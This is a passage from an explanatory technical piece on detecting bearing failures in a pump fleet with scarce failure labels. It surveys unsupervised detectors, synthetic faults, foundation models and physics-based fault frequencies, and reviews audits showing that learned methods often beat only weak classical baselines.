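Even the few failures on record may have doubtful labels. When a bearing seizes, the maintenance log shows when it stopped turning but not when the damage began, so an engineer has to infer the start from the readings. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* calls the point at which a developing fault becomes detectable the "first predicting time". If one engineer labels the bearing's last day as faulty and another labels its last week, their labels differ for 5.2 million windows from a single failure.

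Experts can also agree that a part has a defect and where it is, but draw its edge differently (*From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, 2026). In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Farronato, Avogaro and colleagues (2026) consider crowdsourcing impractical for labelling photographs of bridges and other structures, because it takes expertise to tell tiny signs of decay from harmless shadows.

Labelling those photographs well took five years of work with civil engineers. Farronato and colleagues wrote separate instructions for different cameras and types of structure, and revised them whenever a new ambiguous case turned up. They checked a tenth of the images in each batch and sent the batch back if more than 10% of the defects were missing or wrongly marked. They ended up with about 104,000 labelled defects, though a batch with an error rate just under 10% could pass.

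Public datasets, which engineers often use to choose between models, also have errors. Park and Kang (2026) report in *PaAno* that some supposed anomalies in several popular sensor-data collections for anomaly detection look no different from normal readings. In some collections, anomalies also appear in unrealistic places, such as only at the end of a recording. A model could exploit that pattern without learning anything about faults.

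Researchers have measured the effect of wrong labels most thoroughly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that has long been a standard test of image recognition. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled its validation set, which researchers use to compare models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including a suspension bridge labelled "pier", and that a third of the images showed objects from more than one class. The new labels raised measured accuracy by up to 1.2% for models trained specifically to classify images and by 5% to 6% for general models that handle both images and text. Part of the increase comes from accepting any of several correct answers, but the difference between the two groups' gains is large enough to reverse a close comparison between them.

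Studies disagree about how much wrong labels affect model rankings. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels in a test of whether models report objects that aren't in a picture, and the ranking changed substantially. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) later found a smaller effect on 598 images from a difficult test based on ImageNet. Accepting the corrected labels raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 percentage points, but only about one pair of models in 20 changed order (a Kendall's tau of 0.90). The effect on accuracy could be larger, because the checks missed about a third of the wrong labels that an annotator found.

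One possible reason for the difference is that the errors in *RePOPE* were concentrated in questions whose recorded answer was "yes", so they affected some models more than others. Errors that lower every model's score by a similar amount leave the ranking mostly unchanged. But a pump company can't work out from the ranking alone how many failures its alarm will miss.

Wrong labels may do less harm in training than in testing. *Unification of Closed-Open Industrial Detection Scenarios* (2026) randomly changed 5% of the training labels in a large collection of industrial defects, and the model's average precision, a score between 0 and 1, fell by only 0.006. Random errors tend to cancel out in a large dataset, but they would not cancel out if every technician recorded the start of a fault too late. In a project with only four recorded failures, one wrong label means that 25% of the failure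 labels are wrong.

### A fleet with enough failures

Some industrial projects do have enough data. *Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* covers 72 machines in nine factories over 24 months. Its model takes 30 days of readings from 81 sensor channels on one machine and predicts whether that machine will have a confirmed fault in the next 30 days. The researchers used 43 machines for training, 14 for choosing settings and 15 for the final test. On average in that test, the model predicted 80% of the faults, and 82% of its warnings were correct.

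The main advantage was that the machines broke down often. About 27% of the 30-day prediction periods contained a fault. If faults occurred at random, that would mean nearly four per machine per year, or around 550 over the whole study. The pump fleet would have eight failures in the same time, although it has almost three times as many machines.

The organisation could also combine fault records from all nine factories, because it owned them all and their machines were of one type. Engineers had chosen the sensors with known faults in mind and had synchronised the sensors' clocks. The researchers could also cross-check each fault using three separate sets of records. A company that wants enough labels in two years could start by setting up similar sensors and records now.

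The results apply to new machines in the same nine factories, since all nine contributed to both training and testing. The researchers trained each model only once, so they don't know how much its score would vary between training runs. Counting windows also overstates the amount of independent evidence in the test, because successive 30-day windows on one machine share 719 of their 720 hours.

The same error rates would give much worse results on the pumps. With four failures a year among 200 pumps, the average pump would fail in only about 0.16% of 30-day periods. Even if the model still predicted 80% of the failures and raised false alarms at the same rate, at most about 2% of its warnings would be correct.

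## Working with few or no labels

The pump company may need about ten years to record enough failures to train a detector on labelled faults. Until then, it has to train on something else or use a method that needs no training. It can start with the recordings it already has, nearly all of which come from healthy pumps.

### Learning what healthy vibration looks like

An unsupervised detector can use these healthy recordings to raise an alarm when a new reading is too far from normal. Suppose a pump has run for months at an average RMS of 1.5 mm/s, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 0.2 mm/s. A reading of 2.7 mm/s is six standard deviations above average, so the detector would flag it even though it is far below the fixed limit of 5.0 mm/s.

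A neural network can do the same with the whole vibration signal. An autoencoder, for example, compresses each window into a few numbers and reconstructs the window from them. If it was trained only on healthy windows, it should reconstruct healthy ones well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error serves as the distance.

Healthy recordings are also enough to set the limit. If the company accepts ten needless stops a year, it can replay a year of healthy data from all 200 pumps and raise the limit until the alarm goes off only ten times. But this doesn't show how many failures the alarm would catch.

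The method assumes that the training data contain no hidden faults, that they cover every normal condition, and that a failing bearing changes the measurements. Training data often miss some normal conditions, so a model fitted in summer may treat the thicker liquid of winter as a fault. A yearly competition to detect faulty machines by their sound, without examples of faults, has made this problem part of the task. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (2026) lists the 2021 and 2022 editions as dealing with operating conditions that differed between training and testing.

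More complex models of normal behaviour don't reliably beat simple ones. In *Normality Constraint Learning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four neural networks trained on normal data from each of ten datasets. Their main score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector ranks labelled anomalies above normal readings. On data from a water-pumping system, the four networks scored between 0.16 and 0.22, while a formula that squares the difference between each reading and the previous one scored 0.19.

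Across all ten datasets, the variance of the last 100 readings ranked better on average than any of the four networks. For a vibration that swings around zero, the variance is the square of the RMS, so the pump company's threshold rule is already very close to this baseline.

### Making faults on purpose

A company that wants examples of faults can damage bearings itself. *Global-focal Adaptation with Information Separation for Noise-robust Transfer Fault Diagnosis* (2025) describes the usual techniques: cutting cracks with electric sparks, drilling to imitate places where metal has flaked off, and engraving to imitate pits. The widely used Paderborn collection has 12 bearings with such artificial damage, 14 that wore out in accelerated life tests, and 6 healthy ones.

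The artificial faults have to resemble natural ones, because a model learns whatever distinguishes faulty from healthy examples in its training data. A drilled hole has sharp edges and an undamaged surface around it, so each passing ball produces a clean, regular knock. Natural damage can spread, shed debris and affect both rings. A model that relies on clean knocks may miss natural damage, which would help explain why models trained on Paderborn's artificial damage did poorly on its worn bearings.

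Laboratory conditions can also make the task too easy. In another popular dataset, from Case Western Reserve University, the bearings had well-defined artificial faults and ran at 1,730 to 1,797 revolutions per minute. *Rolling Element Bearing Fault Detection and Diagnosis with One-Dimensional Convolutional Neural Network* (2026) describes these faults as relatively straightforward to classify. A near-perfect score on this dataset is weak evidence that a model would work on pumps in the field.

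Many studies of predictive maintenance use AI4I 2020, a synthetic dataset of 10,000 examples with a failure rate of about 3.3%. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (Dhande, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules that generated the dataset's failures. For example, a simulated machine has an overstrain failure when tool wear multiplied by torque exceeds a threshold, and a power failure when torque multiplied by speed is too low or too high.

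The best model Dhande and colleagues tested cut the cost of failures by 70.8%. This shows that a model can recover rules that someone wrote down, but an engineer who had those rules could program them directly. It doesn't show that the model would find the causes of failure in a real machine.

A generative model can produce additional examples of faults by imitating recorded ones. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), two networks train against each other, one generating artificial examples and the other learning to tell them from real ones. Lazanas and Kampouropoulos (2026), in *Breaking the Homogeneity Assumption*, trained a separate generator for each type of failure, since overheating and overstrain have different causes. Adding the generated examples to the training data improved fault detection more than a single generator or traditional resampling did. However, they used the AI4I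 2020 dataset, whose failures were generated by written rules rather than recorded from real machines.

*Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* (2026) applies GANs to the Case Western and Paderborn recordings of physical bearings, and lets the user choose the fault probability each generated signal should indicate. This could supply borderline cases, which are rare in laboratory collections. But a generator can only learn from the failures it is given, so even thousands of variations made from four failed bearings wouldn't reliably represent a kind of failure that the fleet hasn't had yet.

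### Training in simulation

Simulation works best when engineers know the physics well, as they do for many robots. Rigid limbs, motors and propellers follow well-tested equations, so a simulator can calculate the result of every action and nobody has to label the data. Engineers also vary uncertain quantities, such as friction, weight and delay, between simulated runs. This technique, called domain randomisation, trains the network on a range of conditions that should include those of the real robot.

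Legged robots that learned to walk in simulation have crossed rough outdoor ground. In 2023, a drone trained mainly in simulation beat three human champions in races on a real track. Its developers had used data from real flights to correct the simulator. The micro neural policies that flew a small drone from its own microcontroller were also trained in simulation.

The transfer from simulator to real system isn't always smooth. The motor command oscillated on De Baecke and colleagues' real pendulum, for example. But engineers can see such a problem within seconds and adjust the simulator.

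The pump company would find it much harder to check a simulated bearing failure. An engineer can simulate the vibration from a pit of a given size, because it is mostly a series of knocks passing through a metal housing. It is much harder to predict how the lubricant will break down, how fast the pit will grow and when the bearing will seize. The simulator could therefore provide a reliable label for "pitted" but only a rough guess for "will seize within an hour".

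### Why a good forecaster can miss a fault

The company could also use a model that someone else has trained. Time-series foundation models learn from large collections of measurements from many fields and can then forecast a new series without further training. Chronos, for example, converts readings into a fixed set of symbols and predicts the next ones much as a language model predicts words. To detect faults, an engineer compares each forecast with the actual reading and treats a large error as an anomaly.

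Using forecast error to detect faults assumes that faults are harder to predict than normal behaviour. But a pitted bearing knocks at regular intervals, and once a few knocks are in the model's input, a good forecaster may predict the next one. The error then shrinks while the bearing is still failing. Zhou and colleagues add that a pattern that is abnormal in one field may have been normal in another part of the training data.

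Zhu, Carpentier and Verbeke (2026), in *When Foundation Models are One-Liners*, tested five families of foundation models, including Chronos, at various sizes and input lengths. None was significantly better at detecting anomalies than formulas that fit on one line of code, such as a moving variance or a squared difference.

Zhou and colleagues compared Chronos with three squared-difference rules on 361 series. Each rule predicts a reading from its neighbours and squares the error. They then adapted Chronos and repeated the comparison:

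| How the rule predicts a reading | Series on which unmodified Chronos won | Series on which adapted Chronos won |
|---|---|---|
| The previous reading | 26% | 31% |
| Average of the last three readings | 24% | 33% |
| Average of nearby readings before and after | 26% | 35% |

Many of the series that Chronos did not win must have been ties or narrow losses, because its overall difference from the third rule was not statistically significant (p = 0.246). After the adaptation, the difference was significant (p = 0.0002), although Chronos still won on only about a third of the series.

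The adaptation leaves the foundation model's weights unchanged. It takes five normal samples from the series, finds the main directions in which the model's internal values vary on them, and trains a small add-on that pulls new values towards that normal range. When a fault occurs, the model should then still forecast normal behaviour, which makes the forecast error larger. The add-on has about 14,200 parameters on average and trains in around two seconds. Across eight foundation models and ten datasets, it raised the detection score by an average of 41%.

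The improvement was smaller on the water-pumping data, where Chronos's score rose from 0.21 to 0.23 and the best of the eight adapted models reached only 0.28. The water-pumping system has 44 measurement channels and its anomalies include sensor malfunctions, so the result may not carry over to bearing vibration. Still, it gives the pump company little reason to expect a foundation model to solve its problem without further work.

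Results from other industries are mixed. In *Are Time Series Foundation Models Ready for Oil and Gas Drilling*, a newer version, Chronos-2, beat several small neural networks at detecting two kinds of drilling problem, by a margin that depended on the task. *On the Application of Time-Series Foundation Models for Detecting Long-Context Anomalies* tested two foundation models on three industrial control systems and found that they struggled with long anomalies. One possible reason is that a long anomaly fills the model's input, leaving no normal readings for comparison. A bearing that shakes abnormally for a day could cause the same problem.

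### Detectors trained on synthetic anomalies

A foundation model can also learn to detect anomalies directly. *Towards Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Lan, Le and colleagues, 2026) trains one, TimeRCD, entirely on synthetic series. A program generates each series by combining a trend, a repeating pattern and noise, then inserts anomalies of one or more kinds from a set of over 20, such as a sudden change of frequency. The program records where it put each anomaly, so every label is exact. The same shape is normal in some series and abnormal in others, so the model has to compare each stretch of a series with the rest of it.

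Much of the same team later tested TimeRCD on 532 series from ten datasets. As Lan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Anlu*, report, its average rank among 16 detectors was 2.4, compared with 7.9 for Chronos and 8.5 for a moving variance. Zhou and colleagues got much lower scores for TimeRCD on three of the same datasets:

| Dataset | Tested by | Moving variance | Chronos | TimeRCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
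| IOPS (internet services) | Zhou and colleagues | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| IOPS | Lan, Gao and colleagues | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| UCR (various fields) | Zhou and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| UCR | Lan, Gao and colleagues | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| NAB (various fields) | Zhou and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| NAB | Lan, Gao and colleagues | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

The two teams selected different series from each dataset, which may explain part of the gap. Each team was also promoting its own method. Both found that the moving variance did best of the three on NAB. An engineer can't choose between these detectors from published scores alone and should test them on the company's own recordings, with the moving variance as the baseline.

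Anlu, the newer detector, can make better use of the pump company's healthy data. It takes a recording of normal operation as a second input and compares new readings with it, without retraining. To stop the model from ignoring this reference, Lan, Gao and colleagues trained it on the same series paired with two different references, each of which made different labels correct. For example, a missing pulse is a fault if the reference has a pulse in every cycle, but normal if the reference also skips some.

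On 350 series, adding the reference raised the average score from 0.542 to 0.607. When the researchers replaced the reference with zeros, the score fell to 0.499, so the gain came from the content of the reference. The pump company could give the detector a recording of each pump from the weeks after a bearing change.

### Foundation models for small tables

For maintenance planning, the company could summarise its data in a table instead of analysing raw vibration. Each row might cover one pump for one month, with columns for its average RMS, the rise since the previous month and the bearing's age. The last column would record whether the bearing failed in the following month. The fleet would produce 2,400 rows a year.

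TabPFN is a foundation model for such tables. According to *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026), TabPFN's developers trained it on a large collection of synthetic tables generated from random networks of causes and effects. A user supplies the labelled rows along with the new ones, and TabPFN predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. That takes a fraction of the time needed to tune and fit XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees.

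*TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs' report on the newest version of its own TabPFN model, ranks that version first on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. The original TabPFN accepted up to 1,000 rows, and the new version accepts up to a million.

The pump company needs predictions for later months and sometimes for new pumps, which is harder than filling in random rows of a table. Prior Labs acknowledges that even the best earlier tabular foundation models fell behind well-tuned conventional ones on such tests in *Beyond IID* (2026). It reports that TabPFN-3.5 matches the best conventional methods on these tests for tables of up to 100,000 rows, but that tuned neural networks remain ahead when larger tables are included. The pump table has far fewer than 100,000 rows.

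*TabPFN-2.5* (2025), from Prior Labs, also lists early fault classification in rotating machinery, with scarce data, among the uses of a previous version. But the data still have to include some failures, and only about four of the pump company's 2,400 rows would end in one. Training on synthetic tables can't teach the model which measurements come before a bearing failure in this fleet. TabPFN-3.5 would also have to run on a server, because its 220 million parameters make it far too large for the pump's microcontroller.

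### Calculating the fault frequencies from the bearing's shape

Physical knowledge can replace some of the missing examples. In a ball bearing, the balls roll between an outer ring, which usually stays still, and an inner ring, which turns with the shaft. If the outer ring has a pit, every ball that rolls over it causes a small knock. An engineer can calculate how often this happens from the bearing's dimensions and the shaft speed:

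$$f_{\text{outer}} = \frac{n}{2}\,f_{\text{shaft}}\left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\cos\phi\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of balls, $f_{\text{shaft}}$ the number of shaft turns per second, $d$ the diameter of a ball, and $D$ the diameter of the circle through the centres of the balls. The contact angle $\phi$, at which the balls press on the rings, is zero in a simple bearing that carries only a sideways load. For a pit in the inner ring, the minus sign becomes a plus.

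Suppose the pump's shaft turns 30 times a second, and its bearing has nine 8-millimetre balls on a 40-millimetre circle, with a contact angle of zero. Then

$$f_{\text{outer}} = \frac{9}{2}\times 30\times\left(1-\frac{8}{40}\right) = 108\ \text{Hz}, \qquad f_{\text{inner}} = \frac{9}{2}\times 30\times\left(1+\frac{8}{40}\right) = 162\ \text{Hz}$$

The first result is easy to check. The ring of balls travels around the bearing at 40% of the shaft speed, or 12 times a second. Each of the nine balls hits the pit once per trip, so there are 108 knocks a second.

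A hand-written detector can look for these two frequencies:

1. Record the vibration for one second.
2. Keep only a high-frequency band, such as 2,000 to 4,000 Hz, in which the housing rings after each knock.
3. Trace how the strength of the ringing rises and falls over time.
4. Measure how strongly this trace repeats at 108 and 162 Hz.
5. Raise a warning if either frequency stands out from its neighbours in several recordings in a row.

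The third step is needed because the ringing has a much higher frequency than the knocks that cause it. The one-second recording lets the detector separate frequencies about 1 Hz apart. With the alarm's usual 100-millisecond window, it could separate only frequencies about 10 Hz apart. It might then not distinguish 108 Hz from the 120 Hz vibration that a loose mounting can cause at four times the shaft speed. The balls also slip slightly, so the detector should search a range of about 2% around each calculated frequency.

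The company needs no recorded failures to choose which frequencies this detector checks, and it can set the warning level from healthy recordings. The detector does need the shaft speed. If the pump slows to 27 turns a second, the outer-ring frequency falls to about 97 Hz, so a fleet of variable-speed pumps would need speed sensors or a way to estimate speed from the vibration.

The frequency also doesn't show how bad the damage is. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) points out that three sizes of damage in the Case Western data share the same theoretical frequency at each location. A bearing running out of lubricant may have no pit, and so produce no regular knocks. The detector is therefore best used for early warning of pits, while the RMS limit stays in place to stop the pump.

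### Real failures for the final test

All these substitutes can reduce the number of real failures needed to build a detector, but the company still needs real failures to measure how many it catches. The adaptation of Chronos learned from five normal samples, but Zhou and colleagues could measure the improvement only because their test data had labelled anomalies.

The company required the detector to catch three out of four failures. If a detector catches 11 real failures in a row, the company can be 95% confident that it meets this requirement, because a detector that caught exactly 75% of failures would catch 11 in a row only about 4% of the time ($0.75^{11} \approx 0.042$). At four failures a year, the test would take almost three years. If the detector missed one, the company would need 18 failures in total, including the miss, which would take four and a half years. Failures that engineers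 had already used to choose the detector or adjust its settings wouldn't count.

Technicians could get some evidence sooner by cutting open every bearing they replace and recording any pits. A pit doesn't prove that the bearing was about to seize, so these labels can't replace the test on real failures. But they would show directly whether the warnings at 108 and 162 Hz were correct.

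## Comparing a learned model with a well-built classical method

Once the pump company has a network and some real failures to test it on, it can compare the network with the rule it would replace. Engineers who have gone back to ordinary programs often say that hand-written methods do better in such comparisons, while in research papers the learned model more often comes out ahead. The result depends heavily on how carefully each method was built.

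Suppose the network catches seven of eight failures and the RMS limit catches five (both figures are invented). The network might still be no better than the rule, for any of these reasons:

- **A weak opponent.** The engineers fitted the network to recordings from the fleet but left the limit at 5.0 mm/s for every pump.
- **Unequal quality.** The network stopped 30 healthy pumps and the limit only five. A lower limit would also have caught more failures, at the price of more needless stops.
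- **Different hardware.** The engineers timed the network on a PC and the rule on the pump's microcontroller.
- **Missing costs.** A technician spent two months labelling recordings for the network, and nobody counted that time.
- **Leakage.** Some windows from the test bearings were also in the training data.

The same mistakes can bias a comparison towards the rule. An engineer who compares a network built in an afternoon with an alarm that colleagues have adjusted for ten years will learn little about how well a network could perform.

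### A speed-up that fell from 134 to 3.47

Topology optimisation means deciding where to put material in a part, for example to make it as stiff as possible for a given weight. The usual classical program starts with a rough layout, calculates how it would bend under load, moves material to where it helps most, and repeats the calculation and adjustment many times. A learned model can produce a finished layout without this repetition, and papers often report that it is hundreds or thousands of times as fast.

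Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, tested such claims on a single workstation. They looked most closely at Optimize Any Topology (OAT), a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a design in a series of steps. On a grid of 256 by 256 cells, they changed one part of the comparison at a time:

| Comparison | Classical time per design | OAT's speed-up |
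|---|---|---|
| Times published with OAT | 68.3 s | 134× |
| The same two programs on one workstation | 37.0 s | 78.6× |
| An efficient version of the classical program | 8.8 s | 18.6× |
| The efficient version, stopped at OAT's design quality | about 1.6 s | 3.47× |

OAT took about half a second throughout. The efficient version follows the same optimisation steps as the original but solves the bending equations with a faster method on a graphics processor. All of its components were published before OAT, so OAT's developers could have compared their model with something similar.

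The last step matters because the classical program can keep refining a design that is already as good as OAT's. In one test problem, it matched the quality of OAT's design after only 15 of its 150 rounds, so timing all 150 would overstate the time it needed.

The 3.47 speed-up depends on how equal quality is defined. Before the runs, Yang and Wang planned to compare stiffness alone, and by that rule OAT was 1.72 times as fast. But one classical design reached OAT's stiffness by using more material, so they added a limit on material after the runs. With the limit, the classical program matched OAT in only three of the five problems, and the typical speed-up rose to 3.47. On a larger set of 25 problems, the speed-up was about 1.5 by either rule.

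Some choices in the comparison favoured the classical program. Its stopping point was found by looking back over completed runs, whereas a user would have to decide when to stop without knowing OAT's result. OAT was also run on one design at a time, without the batching and compilation that its own script uses to save time. OAT is therefore probably faster on this grid, but by far less than 134 times. On a coarser 64 by 64 grid, it was slower than the classical program on a graphics processor but faster than a version on an ordinary processor.

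None of these times include the cost of creating OAT. The number of designs needed to repay that cost is

$$N = \frac{\text{time to generate the data and train}}{\text{average time saved per design}}$$

For the 256 by 256 grid, Yang and Wang put $N$ at no more than 5.3 million, while OAT's developers had estimated 2.32 million. A company producing 1,000 designs a day could need up to 14 years to reach the higher figure. A model shared by thousands of companies could be used enough to offset its training, but one that a single company trained for its own parts probably would not be.

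The second method studied in depth, HGTO, represents a design with a graph-based neural network and optimises the network's weights for each new problem. It was 4.9 and 10.8 times as fast as its developers' own classical code on the two largest grids. But it took between 2.0 and 6.5 times as long as an efficient version of that code to reach equal quality in all six two-dimensional problems.

Yang and Wang also ran code for six other methods from a random sample of articles. They could not make a fair comparison for two of them, and the other four gave mixed results:

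| Learned method | Published speed-up | Speed-up when re-tested |
|---|---|---|
| Network that estimates how well a material conducts heat | 2,280–24,747× | 3.6×, against a more accurate classical solver |
| VoroTO, which designs fine cell-like structures | 20,775× | None: the classical method was 4.7× as fast |
| Generator that produces a design in one step | about 10,000× | 16,000–17,000×, against its developers' classical code |
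| Network that helps a classical optimiser take fewer steps | 1.16× | 1.145× |

The classical times in VoroTO's published comparison were projected, not measured. The one-step generator kept its very large speed advantage, but the classical method it was compared with needed more than 4,600 full simulations per design. Yang and Wang did not test alternative classical algorithms, and a better one might greatly reduce that advantage. The modest claimed speedup of 1.16 was almost exactly right, probably because the classical optimiser in that study already used an efficient solver.

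Readers can rarely spot these problems from the articles alone. Language models classified eight of 28 published speed claims as comparing designs of unequal quality, and Yang and Wang counted 11 when they checked. For 15 of the claims, the article gave too little detail to judge whether the classical solver was efficient.

### Weak opponents in other fields

The topology optimisation study took its main rules from an earlier audit of fluid simulation. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, collected 82 articles that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and compared its speed with that of a standard numerical method. Of these, 76 reported that the learned method did better. McGreivy and Hakim considered a comparison fair if it used an efficient classical method and compared the two methods at equal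 accuracy or equal running time. By this standard, 60 of the 76 articles (79%) used a weak baseline.

They then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger classical programs. In nine cases the stronger program was at least 100 times as fast as the classical program in the original comparison, and in seven it beat the learned method. They mostly chose highly cited articles on simple shapes, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. The developers of the three learned methods that weren't beaten were partly right in their claims, even though the original comparisons were weak.

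Only four of the 82 articles reported that learning did worse. McGreivy and Hakim take this as one sign that researchers leave negative results unpublished. An engineer who counts published wins for learning will therefore overestimate how often it wins.

Older audits found similar problems in other fields. A 2019 study of recommender systems, which suggest products or films, examined 18 neural methods. Only seven could be reproduced with reasonable effort, and simple heuristics often beat six of those. In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan gathered reports of data leakage affecting 294 papers across 17 scientific fields. Because they collected known cases, their survey shows how widely leakage occurs but not what share of papers have it. The bearing studies that tested networks on bearings from the training set also had leakage.

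### A Kalman filter tuned on the same data

A classical program can also lose because nobody tuned it. The Kalman filter is a standard method for tracking something that moves, such as an aircraft, from noisy measurements. At each step it predicts the aircraft's position, takes a new radar reading, and moves its prediction part of the way towards the reading:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{prediction} + K \times (\text{reading} - \text{prediction})$$

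If the filter predicts a distance of 100 metres, the radar reads 110 and $K$ is 0.2, the new estimate is 102. The filter calculates $K$ from two groups of settings, one describing how unpredictably the aircraft moves and the other how noisy the radar is. $K$ is smaller when the radar is noisier.

Engineers usually set these values by measuring the noise. This gives the smallest possible average squared error under certain assumptions, including that the motion follows a known linear formula. Aircraft break the assumption about motion when they turn.

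Greenberg, Yannay and Mannor (2023), in *Optimization or Architecture*, set out to beat the Kalman filter with a neural network. Their network tracked simulated radar targets more accurately, but they then noticed that they had trained it to minimise tracking error, while the filter's settings came from noise measurements. When they chose the filter's settings by minimising tracking error on the same training data, the filter beat the network on both sets of simulated flights, so they no longer needed the network for this problem.

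The tuned filter runs as fast as before because only its settings change. Tuning reduced the average squared error from 152 to 84 in a simplified radar problem, and reduced the error by 18% on real videos of pedestrians. Greenberg and colleagues list ten earlier studies that compared a trained network with a filter that had not been trained in the same way. The networks in those studies may still be better, but the experiments can't establish that.

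This result supports fitting to data as much as it supports the classical method. The tuned radar filter has 31 fitted numbers and, like a network, needs training data that include the target's true position. Greenberg and colleagues found that the network's more complicated structure was unnecessary.

Building a network around a Kalman filter can help when the filter's assumptions fail in a way that tuning cannot fix. Suppose a radar occasionally gives a wildly wrong reading. With a gain $K$ of 0.2, the filter moves its estimate 20% of the way towards that reading, but a smaller $K$ would make it too slow to follow real turns. A network can learn to ignore the wild readings and still use the others. *Recursive KalmanNet* (Mortada, Falcon and colleagues, 2025) reports that a network of this kind beat the conventional filter when the measurement noise did not follow a bell curve.

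*Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026) reports a more mixed result for tracking objects on the road. Compared with a Kalman filter for non-linear motion, the learned version reduced the average error in forward position from 0.74 to 0.27 metres but raised the error in sideways speed from 0.34 to 0.57 metres per second. The median position errors were much closer, at 0.13 and 0.11 metres, so the learned filter improved position estimates mainly by avoiding large errors. An engineer should check whether tuning the classical filter on the same recordings would achieve the same improvement before attributing it to the network.

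### Graph networks and a greedy rule

A maintenance manager might have thousands of possible jobs, some of which conflict because they need the same crane. To do as many as possible at once, the manager has to find the largest group of jobs with no conflicts. This is the maximum independent set problem, in which each job is a point in a graph and each conflict is a line between two points. Finding the best answer can take impractically long for large graphs, so programs search for good answers instead.

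In 2022, Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber reported that a graph neural network performed as well as existing solvers or better, and could handle millions of points. One of their test problems was to find the largest group of points in a graph with no two joined by a line. For this problem, they compared the network's running time with only one classical algorithm, on graphs of up to 500 points. In *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022) tried one of the simplest possible rules: add the point with the fewest remaining lines to the group, remove it and its neighbours from the graph, and repeat. On graphs with five lines per point, this greedy rule found groups 6% larger than the network's. Running on a laptop, it was more than 10,000 times as fast as the network on graphs with a million points.

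Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023) replied that their critics had chosen an unrepresentative problem. An improved network matched the greedy rule on graphs with three lines per point and came close on those with five. They argued that such sparse graphs are easy for greedy rules, and that networks would do better on dense ones. In a reply to another critic, they cited their own results on dense graph-colouring problems, where networks had beaten greedy algorithms.

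Matching the greedy rule was still a low standard, since Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi had also listed slower classical methods that did clearly better. The point about dense graphs was a fair one to test, and Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025), in *Unrealized Expectations*, tested it with newer learned methods. On random graphs with 3,000 points and an average of 100 lines per point, the methods found groups of these average sizes:

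| Method | Average size of the group |
|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 184 |
| Four learned methods | 171 to 194 |
| Non-learned search on a graphics processor | 200 |
| KaMIS, a classical solver, on one processor thread | 202 |

The learned methods had a data-centre graphics processor and up to 96 hours for training. They fell further behind the classical methods as the graphs became larger or denser, although Schuetz and colleagues had expected the opposite. On the real-world graphs in the study, almost every method did equally well because those graphs were easy.

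Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi later joined a larger team to build a harder benchmark, described in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026). It used logic puzzles in which a program has to turn each of up to 256 switches on or off so that every rule in a list holds. With three switches per rule, the better of two networks solved 92% of the solvable puzzles and the best classical search solved almost all of them. With four switches per rule, the scores were 67% and 95%. On puzzles with 1,024 switches, larger than any in training, the networks did even worse and took longer than the classical search.

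In *Graph Neural Networks are Heuristics*, Min and Gomes (2026) trained a network to find short round trips through up to 500 cities. Its trips were consistently shorter than those made by always going to the nearest unvisited city, but that rule is a weak baseline because its trips are typically about a quarter longer than the best possible. Min and Gomes name a much stronger classical method, Lin-Kernighan-Helsgaun. They treat a win over the nearest-city rule as evidence that the network has learned to plan the whole trip, which is a narrower claim than that it is the best solver.

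### Weather forecasts

In weather forecasting, learned models have outperformed one of the most thoroughly developed classical programs. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physics-based model called the IFS, which divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between the cells. On 25 February 2025, ECMWF put a learned model, the AIFS, into daily service alongside the IFS. In July it added a version that produces an ensemble, a set of forecasts showing a range of possible outcomes.

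ECMWF reports that both learned models are more accurate than their physics-based counterparts for most measurements, near the ground and higher up. Lee (2026), in *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나*, reports an improvement of as much as 20% for the tracks of tropical cyclones. Learned forecasts also need little computing power. Lee reports that the model the US weather agency introduced in December 2025 finishes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3% of the computing resources of the agency's physics model.

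This comparison avoids most of the faults in the audits. The classical model is strong, because ECMWF has refined the IFS for decades and has good reason to want it to do well. It is also still improving. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that the physics ensemble's errors for temperature and wind near the ground were 10% smaller than before. Leakage can't help a forecast of next week's weather, because that weather hasn't happened yet.

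An average score can hide poor performance on the most dangerous days. Lee describes a study from May 2026 in which the physics model consistently beat three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. One explanation is that a learned model is trained on few or no examples of weather beyond existing records. Another is that the study used a single forecast from each model.

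If tomorrow's maximum temperature is equally likely to be 38 or 42 °C and the local record is 41, a model trained to minimise squared error will forecast the average, 40, and so miss every record of this kind. An ensemble would show a 50% chance of a record, which is correct and more useful to a hospital.

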